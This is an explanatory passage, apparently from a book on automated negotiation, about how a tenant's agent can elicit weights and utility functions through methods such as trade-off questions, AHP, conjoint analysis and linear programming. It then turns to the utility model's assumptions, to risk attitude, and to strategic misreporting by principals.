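The agent can also elicit amounts like the 240 pounds for a longer lease and calculate the weights from them. In *trade-off weighting*, the tenant compares two deals, and the agent adjusts one until the tenant finds them equally good. The first might be 900 pounds for 6 months and the second 1,200 pounds for 12 months, both unfurnished. The tenant prefers the first, so the agent raises its rent step by step until the tenant has no preference. If that happens at 960 pounds, a rent cut from 1,200 to 960 pounds is worth as much to the tenant as the longer lease. This cut covers 240 of the 300 pounds in the rent range, so the lease's weight is 0.8 times that of rent. A similar question about furniture, with an answer of 990 pounds, gives a ratio of 0.7. Dividing 1, 0.8 and 0.7 by their sum gives weights of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28 again.

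These questions resemble the decisions the agent will make, and people's answers take more account of the range. But they are harder to answer, and Fischer found that they have their own bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods did. If the tenant exaggerates the value of money, the agent will concede too much on the lease to save rent. Since each method has a different weakness, an agent could get a first set of weights from swing points and then test each weight with one trade-off question, such as "Would you pay 240 pounds a month more for a 12-month lease?"

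Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *Acquiring user tradeoff strategies and preferences for negotiating agents*, built a tool that asks students renting accommodation trade-off questions. It starts with a short interview to choose two issues to trade. For instance, if a student objects to moving often, the tool suggests trading rent against distance from the university, because a short lease would mean another move. The tool then draws a default curve, a straight line on which both issues matter equally. Acting as a letting agent, it asks for the longest walk the student would accept if the rent fell from £380 to £350 a month, then to £290, then to £230. The student's answers reshape the curve, and the student can drag other points on it. Finally, the student marks which stretches of the curve are fully satisfactory, partly satisfactory or unacceptable.

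This *default-then-adjust* method is meant to save effort. In a trial with 40 people, users needed on average 4.3 interactions in the interview, 8.4 to shape the curve and 6.4 to set their satisfaction along it. Asking about every combination of 11 rents and 11 distances would take 121 questions. Luo and colleagues had no independent record of what users wanted, so they counted a result as accurate once the user was satisfied with it. That test doesn't distinguish a user whose preferences match the curve from one who left the default alone because it looked reasonable. The tool also handles only two issues at a time, so an agent would still need a way to compare a deal on this curve with one that has better furniture.

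### Comparing issues in pairs

In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), the user compares two issues at a time. Saaty's *How To Make A Decision* gives a scale where 1 means the two are equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. With *n* issues there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the tenant answers three questions, and someone negotiating over five issues answers ten.

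In Saaty's example, a hospital is choosing how to care for terminally ill patients. The planners judge benefits to patients 3 times as important as benefits to the hospital and 5 times as important as benefits to society. They also judge benefits to the hospital 3 times as important as benefits to society, although their first two answers imply a ratio of 5/3. AHP finds weights that fit all three answers as closely as possible, here 0.64 for patients, 0.26 for the hospital and 0.11 for society. Putting the ratios in a table, dividing each entry by its column total and averaging along the rows gives nearly the same weights. AHP also compares the inconsistency of the answers with that of random ones. Here it is about 3% as large, and Saaty suggests a limit of around 5% for three items.

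The extra questions help catch careless answers, which a simple list of points does not. But a tenant who is asked only which issue is "more important" can ignore the ranges here too, so the questions should be about swings. The scale is also coarse for issues of similar weight. Our tenant's true ratios are 1.25 for rent against lease, 1.43 for rent against furniture and 1.14 for lease against furniture. A tenant who has to answer in whole numbers and wants to show that rent matters most might say 2, 2 and 1. This gives weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and offers A and B tie at 0.50. Saaty allows values from 1.1 to 1.9 for close comparisons, but someone who can tell 1.2 from 1.4 could probably have given swing points directly.

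Decision analysts also criticize AHP for *rank reversals*, in which adding or removing an option changes the order of the others. That would be a problem in a negotiation, where new proposals keep arriving. Morton points to MACBETH as an alternative for people who are reluctant to put numbers on their feelings. The user describes the difference between two options in words, from "very weak" to "extreme", and the software finds scores that fit the descriptions and flags any that conflict. The method also works for weights if the user compares swings.

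### Working backwards from whole deals

All these methods ask about parts of a deal. Conjoint analysis, which can also put a price on a single product, instead works back from judgements of complete deals to the scores of their parts, called *part-worths*. Green, Krieger and Wind, in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe it as marketers' favourite way to find out how buyers make trade-offs. The researcher doesn't need to show every combination, because a well-chosen fraction of them is enough. The tenant could rate just these four deals from 0 to 100:

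| Deal | Tenant's rating |
|---|---|
| 1,200 pounds, 6 months, unfurnished | 0 |
| 1,200 pounds, 12 months, furnished | 60 |
| 900 pounds, 6 months, furnished | 68 |
| 900 pounds, 12 months, unfurnished | 72 |

The two deals at 900 pounds average 70 points and the two at 1,200 average 30, so lowering the rent from 1,200 to 900 is worth 40 points. Each pair contains one long lease and one short, and one furnished flat and one unfurnished, so those issues cancel out. The same subtraction gives 66 − 34 = 32 for the lease and 64 − 36 = 28 for furniture.

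The tenant judges offers in the form the landlord will use and never has to think about weights. But four ratings are just enough to find the baseline and three swings, so the agent can't detect a mistake. If the tenant had rated the last deal 82 instead of 72, the rent and lease swings would each have risen by 5 points and the furniture swing would have fallen by 5. Rating more deals would average out such errors but take more work. The design can also influence the answers, since an issue tends to look more important when the researcher shows more intermediate options for it.

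People may still struggle to rate a deal from 0 to 100. Putting deals in order is easier. In 1982 Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos published UTA, a method that turns a ranking of example deals into an additive utility function. It uses *linear programming*, a standard technique that finds the best values of unknown quantities when the goal and all the restrictions are weighted sums of those quantities. UTA finds scores that reproduce the person's ranking or, if none exist, scores with the smallest total error.

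UTA needs a complete ranking of the example deals. Tsimpoukis and colleagues also use linear programming, but their method accepts any set of pairwise comparisons, even if the user has never compared some of the deals with each other. It extends a 1973 method by Srinivasan and Shocker, which works out the weights from pairwise comparisons but needs the option scores in advance. To find both at once, Tsimpoukis and colleagues combine each weight and score into one unknown, φ*ᵢ* = *wᵢvᵢ*. For every comparison in which the user prefers deal *o* to deal *o′*, they add a slack variable *z*, which measures how far the function falls short of agreeing. The program is then

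$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & \sum z_{o,o'}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_{o,o'}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[\varphi_i(o_i)-\varphi_i(o'_i)\bigr]\ge 0 \quad\text{for each comparison}\\
& \sum_{i=1}^{m}\varphi_i(\omega^*_i)=1,\qquad z_{o,o'}\ge 0,\quad \varphi_i\ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

where ω\* is the best possible outcome, which the user must identify. Without that condition, the program could set every φ to zero and satisfy all the comparisons with ties.

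### One ranking, many sets of weights

When the option scores are already known, only the weights remain to be found, and the program is small enough to write out in full. Say the tenant ranks three deals: offer A first, offer B second, and last a deal C at 1,200 pounds for 6 months, furnished. With *r*, *l* and *f* for the weights of rent, lease and furniture, A scores 0.5*r* + *l*, B scores *r* and C scores *f*. The program becomes

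$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & z_1+z_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z_1+(0.5r+l)-r\ge 0\\
& z_2+r-f\ge 0\\
& r+l+f=1,\qquad r,\,l,\,f,\,z_1,\,z_2\ge 0
\end{aligned}$$

The weights fit perfectly whenever *l* is at least half of *r* and *r* is at least *f*, because both slack variables are then zero.

| Weights (rent, lease, furniture) | A | B | C | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0 |
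| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ranking rules out the tenant's importance ratings, in the last row, but the other three rows fit it equally well and would lead to very different bargaining. The longer lease is worth 175 pounds a month in the second row and 1,050 in the third, which is more than three times the whole range of rents. Guo, Müller and Weinhardt (2003), in *Elicitation of User Preferences for Multi-attribute Negotiation*, noted the same weakness in an IBM method that derived weights from a ranking of bids. They chose to learn mainly from deals that the user had rated, because a ranking alone restricts the weights so little.

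Many sets of weights fit the ranking, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A standard solver often stops at a corner of the permitted region. One corner here is *r* = 0, *l* = 1, *f* = 0, which ignores money and treats B and C as tied. UTA excludes ties by requiring a small gap between deals that the person ranked one above the other. Another rule makes the smallest gap as large as possible. In this example it gives 0.40, 0.60 and 0, so the agent would give up the furniture for nothing in return. Averaging the corners of the region avoids such extremes. The other two corners are (0.67, 0.33, 0) and (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), and the average of all three is about 0.36, 0.51 and 0.13. This is a reasonable compromise, but it still overstates the lease's weight considerably, and no calculation on the same ranking could reveal the error.

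Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, say that choosing a single function is arbitrary unless the person makes the choice, and that few people know how to. Their method keeps every function that fits the person's ranking. For any two deals, it finds the smallest and largest possible difference in utility. If even the smallest difference is zero or more, the first deal is certainly at least as good as the second. The tenant's ranking implies, for example, that 1,200 pounds for 12 months, furnished, is at least as good as 1,050 pounds for 6 months, furnished, although the tenant ranked neither. It doesn't determine whether, at 1,200 pounds, the tenant would prefer a long lease without furniture or a short one with it, because the difference in utility ranges from −0.2 to 1. An agent that knows which comparisons are unresolved can ask about one or avoid offers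 that depend on it.

More comparisons shrink the permitted region. Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested their program on simulated users, and with about 50 ranked outcomes it estimated the order of all 7,203 almost perfectly. That is less than 1% of the comparisons in a full ranking, but 50 outcomes is a long list for a person to put in order, and the simulated users never made mistakes. The version that already knew the option scores did even better, though much of its accuracy came from those scores. With no comparisons and every weight set to 0.2, its estimated order already had a correlation above 0.7 with the true order.

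The choice of examples can make ranking easier. Wachowicz and Roszkowska use a list in which every deal has the best option on all issues except one. Any two deals differ on at most two issues, so each comparison is a simple trade-off. For the tenant, the list might include 900 pounds for 6 months, furnished, and 900 pounds for 12 months, unfurnished. If the tenant prefers the second, the length of the lease has more weight than the furniture.

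If the total slack can't reach zero, no additive function matches the answers. Tsimpoukis and colleagues take this to mean that at least one judgement is wrong, and the slack variables help to locate it. But the tenant may have preferences that a sum can't represent, or UTA may have used too few straight segments to draw the scores. Showing the tenant the conflicting comparisons is therefore safer than silently accepting the nearest fit.

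### Putting "no deal" on the scale

The agent can use weights and scores to tell which offer is better, but to decide when to refuse both, it also needs a reservation value on the same 0-to-1 scale. If the tenant's alternative is another flat, the agent can score it like any other deal. A furnished flat at 1,100 pounds for 6 months scores 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.28 = 0.41. The agent should therefore accept offer A, at 0.52, if nothing better is likely, and refuse offer B, at 0.40. With the importance ratings, the other flat would score 0.40 and offer B 0.60, so the agent would accept offer B even though the tenant slightly prefers the other flat.

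The margin between B and the other flat is only about 10 pounds a month, well within the error of any of these methods, so it would be sensible to ask the tenant directly which they prefer. The tenant will also take into account any differences that the formula leaves out, such as distance from work.

A friend's sofa has no lease or rent to score, but the agent can place it on the scale by asking for a deal that is exactly as good: "At what rent would you be just as happy to stay on the sofa as to take an unfurnished flat for six months?" An answer of 1,050 pounds gives a reservation value of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the tenant would take such a flat even at 1,200 pounds, the agent should ask about higher rents. If the tenant's limit is 1,300 pounds, the reservation value is −0.13, so every deal within the original ranges is better than no deal.

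Many systems skip this step and give no deal a score of 0, as Renting and colleagues did when they trained their agent. In the negotiations that Tsimpoukis and colleagues simulate, both sides get 0 if they reach the deadline without a deal. Wachowicz and Roszkowska set the reservation levels to 0 because their case materials didn't describe the parties' alternatives. For the tenant, a score of 0 would rate the sofa the same as the worst flat on offer.

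An agent should record the equivalent deal as well as the reservation value. If later answers raise the weight of rent to 0.60, an unfurnished flat at 1,050 pounds for 6 months scores 0.30 instead of 0.20, so the reservation value must also rise to 0.30. An agent that kept the old 0.20 could accept the same flat at 1,100 pounds, which the tenant has already said is worse than the sofa.

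## The assumptions behind the utility function and how to test them

The agent uses the tenant's answers to a few questions to score deals the tenant has never considered. This works only if the tenant's preferences have the structure the formula assumes. Each assumption implies how the tenant would answer some further question, so the agent can test the assumption by asking that question.

### Ranking every pair of deals

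An agent that scores every deal can compare any two of them, so it assumes *completeness*, meaning that the tenant either prefers one of the two or finds them equally good. It also assumes *transitivity*, meaning that a tenant who thinks X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also thinks X at least as good as Z. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines a preference ranking as a relation with both properties, known as a total preorder. For a finite list of deals, these properties guarantee that some utility function represents the tenant's preferences, but not that an additive one does.

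Someone who can't choose between two deals may find them equally good or may not know how to compare them. Improving one deal slightly separates the two cases. Suppose the tenant can't choose between a friend's spare room and a flat at 1,050 pounds, so the agent asks again with the flat at 1,040. If the tenant found the two equally good, they should now prefer the flat. If they still can't choose, they haven't worked out how much privacy is worth to them, and the agent shouldn't record a tie. It can instead ask for two rents, one at which the tenant would certainly take the flat and one at which they would certainly refuse it. If the answers are 1,000 and 1,100, the agent should check with the tenant about any offer in between.

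To test transitivity, the agent picks three deals and asks about each pair separately. Suppose the landlord will also consider a 9-month lease, and the three deals are 1,000 pounds for 6 months, 1,060 for 9 and 1,120 for 12. A tenant who treats 60 pounds as too little to matter will choose 9 months over 6 and 12 months over 9. But when comparing 6 months with 12, the same tenant may decide that 120 pounds is too much and choose 6. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can reproduce them.

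A landlord could exploit this by twice offering three more months for 60 pounds. If the agent checks each step with the tenant, the tenant will approve both and end up with a deal they like less than the original. The agent can avoid this by showing the tenant all three deals together and asking for a ranking. Looking for circles also helps when an additive function doesn't fit someone's answers. A circle means the person made a mistake or changed their mind. If there is no circle, the answers may be consistent, and then the problem is the additive formula.

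### When one issue changes the value of another

An additive function requires *preferential independence*. Boutilier and colleagues define it for a group of issues X and the remaining issues Y. X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all options *x*₁ and *x*₂ of X and all options *y*₁ and *y*₂ of Y,

$$x_1y_1 \succsim x_2y_1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_1y_2 \succsim x_2y_2$$

where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In other words, the person's ranking of the options in X stays the same whatever happens on the other issues. An additive function always has this property, for every group of issues, because the scores for Y are the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

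Tenants who violate this assumption are easy to find. For example, someone with furniture in storage may prefer a furnished flat for 6 months, because moving everything in and out again isn't worth the trouble, but an unfurnished one for 12. The 6-month preference requires "furnished" to score higher than "unfurnished", and the 12-month preference requires the opposite, so no single set of scores and weights can represent both.

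A failure can also be harder to see. Our original tenant always prefers a furnished flat, so asking which they prefer at each lease length would not reveal the problem. The agent found that furniture was worth 210 pounds a month to them, but it asked about 6-month leases. Suppose that figure reflects the cost of buying a bed, a desk and a sofa, which would be 6 × 210 = 1,260 pounds. Spread over 12 months, the same purchase costs only 105 pounds a month.

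Now the landlord offers a 12-month lease at 1,000 pounds a month unfurnished or 1,150 furnished. The additive function scores these at 0.59 and 0.67, so the agent takes the furnished flat. The tenant pays an extra 150 pounds a month for furniture worth 105 to them, and so loses 540 pounds over the year.

One extra question would have prevented this: "How much more a month would you pay for a furnished flat on a 6-month lease, and how much on a 12-month lease?" If the amounts are close, the additive function is good enough. If they differ, as here, the agent can add a correction that applies only when the lease is long and the flat is furnished:

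$$u = 0.40\,v_{\text{rent}} + 0.32\,L + 0.28\,F - 0.14\,LF$$

*L* is 1 for a 12-month lease and 0 for a 6-month one, and *F* is 1 for a furnished flat and 0 for an unfurnished one. The correction of 0.14 is the missing 105 pounds converted at the tenant's rate of 0.40 per 300 pounds. The furnished flat now scores 0.53 and the agent chooses the unfurnished one. The best possible deal scores 0.86 instead of 1, but dividing every score and the reservation value by 0.86 restores the scale without changing any decision.

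Redefining the issues is sometimes simpler. The agent could treat lease and furniture as a single issue with four options and keep the additive formula, or it could replace rent with the total monthly cost of rent and furniture.

### Models that allow interactions, and their cost

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) allows for interactions between issues without requiring the person to give numbers. For each issue, the person names the other issues that affect their preference, then ranks the options for every combination of outcomes on those other issues. Each ranking assumes everything else is equal. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable. The tenant with furniture in storage could say that their preference about furniture depends on the lease, and rank the furniture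 options for each lease length.

These statements are easy to make, but they don't settle trade-offs between issues, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. A CP-net also can't express our original tenant's interaction, because the lease changes how much the furniture is worth but not the order of the tenant's preferences. Even when a network settles a comparison, finding the answer can take a very long time. According to *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012), the problem is NP-complete for one class of networks in which every issue has two options, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

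An agent that has to choose an offer can't leave deals unranked, so Aydoğan (2011), in *Negotiating with Qualitative Preferences*, uses rules of thumb to turn a CP-net into estimated utilities. The agent can then use ordinary bargaining strategies. Aydoğan compares these agents with others that had a *UCP-net*, which is a CP-net with numbers attached. In a UCP-net for wine, for example, a Californian off-dry rosé scores 4.0 for being rosé, 0.95 for a Californian region given that it is rosé, and 0.90 for being off-dry given that it is rosé, or 5.85 in all. Aydoğan reports that good rules of thumb let the agent negotiate with "high performance", but the agent still has to guess the strength of preferences from their order, so two people with the same CP-net would get the same agent even if they had very different views about money.

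*Utility graphs* keep the numbers. Each issue is a point with its own weight, and a line between two points carries a correction like the −0.14 above. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, give a buyer who values two items at 7 and 5 separately but at only 7 together, so the line between them carries −5. A line can also join three or more issues. The number of weights and corrections grows quickly if the designer allows every possible interaction:

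| Yes-or-no issues | Additive | Plus all pairs | Plus all larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | about 10¹⁵ |

Most pairs of issues probably don't interact, so a graph needs few numbers (only 100 for 50 issues and 50 lines). But the agent must get those numbers before it looks for a deal. When Robu and Klein's mediating program searched for the best joint deal by querying two software agents, it needed about 60,000 queries for 50 issues on the most favourable kind of graph, and about 800,000 on the least favourable. A tenant couldn't answer that many queries, and the program needed 4 to 5.5 times as many when it asked only which of two deals an agent preferred, instead of asking for exact utilities.

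*Generalized additive independence* (GAI) divides the issues into groups that may overlap and adds up one score per group. If furniture interacts with both the lease and a storage room, the utility function is

$$u = u_1(\text{rent}) + u_2(\text{lease},\text{furniture}) + u_3(\text{furniture},\text{storage})$$

Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, explain why the overlap makes questions harder to ask. Adding 5 to every furnished option in *u*₂ and subtracting 5 from every furnished option in *u*₃ leaves the score of every complete deal unchanged. The scores within a group therefore have no meaning by themselves, and "How good is a furnished flat for 6 months?" has no definite answer. The agent has to fix the linked issue first, for example by asking, "Suppose the flat has no storage room. Would you rather have it furnished for 6 months or unfurnished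 for 12?" It doesn't need to mention rent, as long as the rent is the same for both.

This keeps each question short but requires many of them. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier model a database of 186 rental apartments with eight features, using a GAI function with 156 numbers to find. Their car-rental model has 26 features and 378 numbers, and covers more than 61 billion possible cars. On the car model, about 50 well-chosen yes-or-no questions halved the error in the final recommendation. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, and the researchers had told the program in advance which features belonged together. Real users would probably need to answer more questions, including some to discover the groups.

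Interactions also make it harder for the agent to find good offers. With an additive function, it can find its principal's best deal by picking the best option on each issue separately. If issues interact, it may have to consider whole deals, and 10 issues with 10 options each already give 10¹⁰ possible offers (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016, *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*).

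For an individual with a few issues to settle, the best compromise seems to be an additive function with one or two corrections for issues that interact. The agent could ask the person which issues interact, or have a domain expert list the likely pairs, and test only those. Most people would lose patience if it checked all 45 pairs among 10 issues.

### The same preference, asked in two ways

Predicting people's choices from the prices they state, or inferring weights from their choices, depends on the assumption that the form of the question doesn't affect which option they prefer. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that this assumption can fail. In three experiments, people chose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a high chance of winning, and the other had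 a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

In an interview after the experiment, Lichtenstein questioned a student who had done this repeatedly. The two bets, in points, were:

| | Chance of winning | Otherwise | Average result | Student's bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 | lose 150 | +385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 | lose 100 | +386 | 400, 400, 400 |

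The student chose B over A all three times. An agent that relied on the bids would give up B plus 100 points to get A, even though the student preferred B alone to A.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and, as in anchoring, usually adjust it down by too little. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. They found the reversals again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, for losing bets as well as winning ones, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Neither a lack of incentives nor the laboratory setting therefore accounts for the reversals. *Attention and salience in preference reversals* calls the pattern empirically robust and says it contradicts any theory in which people rely on a single value for each option.

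One interpretation is that the student really prefers B and that pricing distorts the answer. A more radical one is that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and build one when asked from whatever the question brings to mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book named after this idea, *The Construction of Preference*. If people do build preferences this way, asking more questions won't necessarily bring the agent closer to a true valuation, because different questions may produce different valuations.

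Even on this view, some preferences are more stable than others. The two bets have almost the same average result, so a small shift of attention can reverse which one people prefer, but hardly anyone would choose a rent of 1,200 pounds over one of 900 for the same flat. For a negotiation agent, such reversals are therefore mainly a concern between deals with similar scores.

The agent can test for preference reversals by asking about the same trade-off in two ways. Suppose the tenant has said that a 12-month lease is worth 240 pounds a month more to them than a 6-month one. The agent can later offer a choice between a 6-month lease at 950 pounds a month and a 12-month lease at 1,150. The longer lease costs only 200 pounds a month more, so the tenant should choose it. If they choose the shorter one, the agent should show them both answers and ask which they stand by. If they can't decide,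 the agent should treat the longer lease's extra value as a range. If the agent can't ask again, the choice is the better guide, because the tenant will also be making a choice when they accept or refuse a complete deal.

### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

A person's ranking of deals is enough to pick the best of several guaranteed offers, but not to decide whether to risk holding out for a better one. Two people with the same ranking, and even the same strengths of preference, can feel differently about taking that risk.

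The tenant's bisection scores form a *value function*, which describes how strongly they prefer one guaranteed deal to another, so equal differences in score stand for equal improvements. A *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function* describes preferences between gambles, where the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The usual way to measure it is the *standard gamble*, in which the person compares a guaranteed deal with a gamble that gives the best deal with probability *p* and the worst deal otherwise. If the worst deal scores 0 and the best scores 1, the utility of the guaranteed deal is the value of *p* at which the person has no preference. The agent can choose this scale because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which gambles the person prefers.

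On the tenant's value function, a rent of 1,080 pounds scores 0.4. But if the tenant dislikes uncertainty, they might say that a fixed rent of 1,080 is as good as a coin toss between 900 and 1,200. That rent would then have a utility of 0.5, although its value is 0.4.

Suppose the landlord offers 1,080, and the agent thinks that holding out will lower the rent to 900 with probability 0.45 and otherwise raise it to 1,200. Holding out is worth 0.45 on either scale. An agent that uses the value function rates the offer at 0.4 and holds out, while one that uses the utility function rates it at 0.5 and accepts, as the tenant would want.

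The additive formula also requires a stronger assumption when outcomes are risky. Braziunas and Boutilier give the exact condition, called *additive independence*. The person must be indifferent between two gambles whenever each option of each issue has the same probability in both. The agent can test this by asking the person to compare two coin-toss gambles.

- Heads, 900 pounds for 12 months; tails, 1,200 pounds for 6 months.
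- Heads, 900 pounds for 6 months; tails, 1,200 pounds for 12 months.

Both tosses give an even chance of each rent and of each lease length, so an additive utility function must score them the same. A tenant who dreads the high rent and the short lease together will prefer the second toss, which never combines them. The agent can still use the additive value function to rank deals whose terms are certain. To handle gambles, it can add one curve that converts a deal's total value into utility. Fitting the curve takes two or three questions about gambles between complete deals.

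### How curvature changes the split

Curvature also matters when a program uses both sides' utilities to propose a fair deal. The best-known rule for this is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950, and which Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, name among the foundations of their work on agents. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over no deal:

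$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities of no deal. If one side's utilities all double, every product doubles and the same deal still comes out on top. If they all rise by 3, *d* rises by 3 too, and the gain is unchanged. This is useful, because there is no common unit for comparing two people's satisfaction.

A change in the curve is different. Let two parties divide 100 dollars, with nothing for either if they fail to agree. The second party's utility equals the dollars they receive. If the first party gets *x* dollars and has utility √*x*, the solution maximizes √*x* (100 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

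$$\frac{100-x}{2\sqrt{x}}-\sqrt{x}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 100-x=2x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=33.3$$

| First party's utility for *x* dollars | First party's share |
|---|---|
| *x* | 50.0 |
| 10*x* + 3 | 50.0 |
| √*x* | 33.3 |
| *x*² | 66.7 |

All four functions rank sums of money in the same order, since more is always better. The party with the square-root function gets a smaller share because, at an even split, giving up a dollar lowers their utility by only about 1% and raises the other party's by 2%. Moving money to the other party therefore raises the product of their utilities until the split reaches 33.3 to 66.7.

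If the square-root utility was inferred from choices between gambles, this result has a rationale. Someone with that utility values a certain 25 dollars as much as a coin toss for 100 dollars, so they have more to fear from a breakdown and might settle for less. If it was inferred from how much pleasure each extra dollar brings, the result lacks that rationale, because Nash's theory deals with preferences under risk. A mediator should therefore ask both parties what certain sum they would take in place of a coin toss for the full amount. The mediator should also expect the parties to notice that their answers affect the split, since a risk-averse party who pretends to be risk-neutral gets 50 dollars instead of 33.3.

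### Telling the agent the truth

A principal may also have a reason to mislead their own agent. For example, a buyer might understate the most they would pay because they expect this to make the agent bargain harder, as it would with a simple agent.

Suppose a good is worth 100 pounds to the buyer, and the seller's cost *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller's agent reports the cost truthfully, the buyer's agent passes on whatever limit *r* the buyer gives it, and if *r* is at least *c* the good changes hands at the midpoint of the two. The buyer's expected gain is

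$$\int_0^r \left(100-\frac{r+c}{2}\right)\frac{dc}{100} = r-\frac{3r^2}{400}$$

which is highest at *r* = 66.7.

| Reported limit | Chance of a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (true) | 100% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 66.7 | 67% | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 44.4 | 44% | 29.6 | 4.9 |
| 33.3 | 33% | 25.0 | 2.8 |

Lying raises the buyer's gain by a third, even though it eliminates a third of the deals, all of which would have left both sides better off. The lost deals are with high-cost sellers, where the buyer had less to gain, and the lower price on the remaining deals more than makes up for the loss. The two sides' combined gain falls from 50 to 44.4.

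Economists call this *strategic delegation*, which means choosing a representative, or the representative's goals, to influence the other side. In the 1980s, John Vickers showed, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, that a firm's owners can profit from rewarding its manager for sales as well as profits, because rivals cut their output when they face an aggressive manager. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same incentive for people who use learning algorithms. In their model, each agent works from the figures its user entered and plays a game repeatedly, adjusting until no single fixed action would have done better in hindsight.

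In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms with production costs of 1/2 per unit decide how much to produce. If both tell their agents the truth, each earns 1/36. If one reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. But the other firm has the same incentive to lie, and when both report 2/5, the best report for each given the other's, each earns only 1/50. In other games, mutual misreporting left both users better off than telling the truth would have, or just as well off. Kolumbus and Nisan also report that users of learning agents have reason to misreport in second-price auctions, where a person bidding directly can do no better than to bid their true value.

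Kolumbus and Nisan studied repeated games, but strategic reporting can leave both sides worse off in one-off bargaining too. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the split-the-difference rule when the buyer and seller both choose their reports strategically. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, then in the simplest equilibrium they trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. They therefore trade 28% of the time, compared with 50% if both are truthful, and each side's average gain falls from 8.3 to 7.0.

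This doesn't mean that the buyer should lie to a capable agent. An agent told that the good is worth 100 can report 66.7 itself and earn the same 33.3. If it discovers that the seller's cost can't be above 50, it can report 50 instead, which is now the best report. A buyer who fixed a limit beforehand couldn't have known this. And if the rules allow further offers and the seller won't go below 80, the agent can buy at 80 and leave the buyer 20 better off, whereas an agent told that the limit is 66.7 will walk away.

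If a buyer understates a good's value to an agent that already shades its reports, the value is shaded twice. If the buyer says the good is worth 66.7, the agent would report two thirds of that, 44.4. The buyer's expected gain drops to 29.6, and more than half the deals are lost. With several issues, a false limit or weight can also hide a trade that both sides would have welcomed.

The best argument for misreporting is that an agent with a false limit can't agree to a price above it. A seller who knows that the agent will raise its offer has good reason to wait, but an agent told that it can't pay more than 66.7 won't offer more. This works only if the seller believes the limit is real, and the buyer still loses every deal above that price. It is safer to give the agent two figures, the buyer's true value and the highest price the agent may accept without asking. The agent can then bargain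 firmly up to the second figure and refer anything above it to the buyer.

Misreporting also makes sense when the agent simply passes on its instructions or serves someone else's interests. Kolumbus and Nisan note that online platforms often supply the agents that advertisers use, and that such an agent may serve the auctioneer more than the advertiser. Better rules can reduce the incentive to misreport. Zlotkin and Rosenschein ask that a protocol be stable, so that no designer gains by building a manipulative agent. But when they compared two ways of handling agents' private declarations of what their goals are worth, the more stable one was less efficient.

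Further questions won't expose a deliberate lie about the buyer's limit, but the agent can remove the motive to lie by explaining, before it asks, that it will keep the limit secret and try to pay less. The buyer has a clear reason to correct a false limit only when the seller makes a final offer above it, so the agent should always report that offer before walking away.

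## Choosing which questions to ask when each one costs the user effort

An agent that checked every assumption about the tenant's preferences would have to ask dozens of questions, and few tenants would answer them all. The agent therefore needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop.

Because the agent doesn't know its principal's utility function, most researchers who work on this problem have it hold a probability distribution over the functions the principal might have. Before the first question, the agent might treat every set of issue weights as equally likely. Each answer rules out the functions that would have led to a different answer. The agent can ask for a number ("How good is this deal, from 0 to 1?") or for a comparison between two deals. Robu and Klein call these value queries and comparison queries.

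Each query also carries a penalty, in units of utility, for the principal's time and irritation. Our tenant gives rent a weight of 0.40 over a range of 300 pounds, so a penalty of 0.01 is as bad for them as paying 7.50 pounds more a month.

### Halving the possibilities before the talks

Magra and colleagues choose questions to ask before the negotiation starts. They rate each question by the least it could teach the agent, which they call its *information potential*:

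$$I(q)=\min_{a}\bigl[-\log_2 \Pi(a)\bigr]$$

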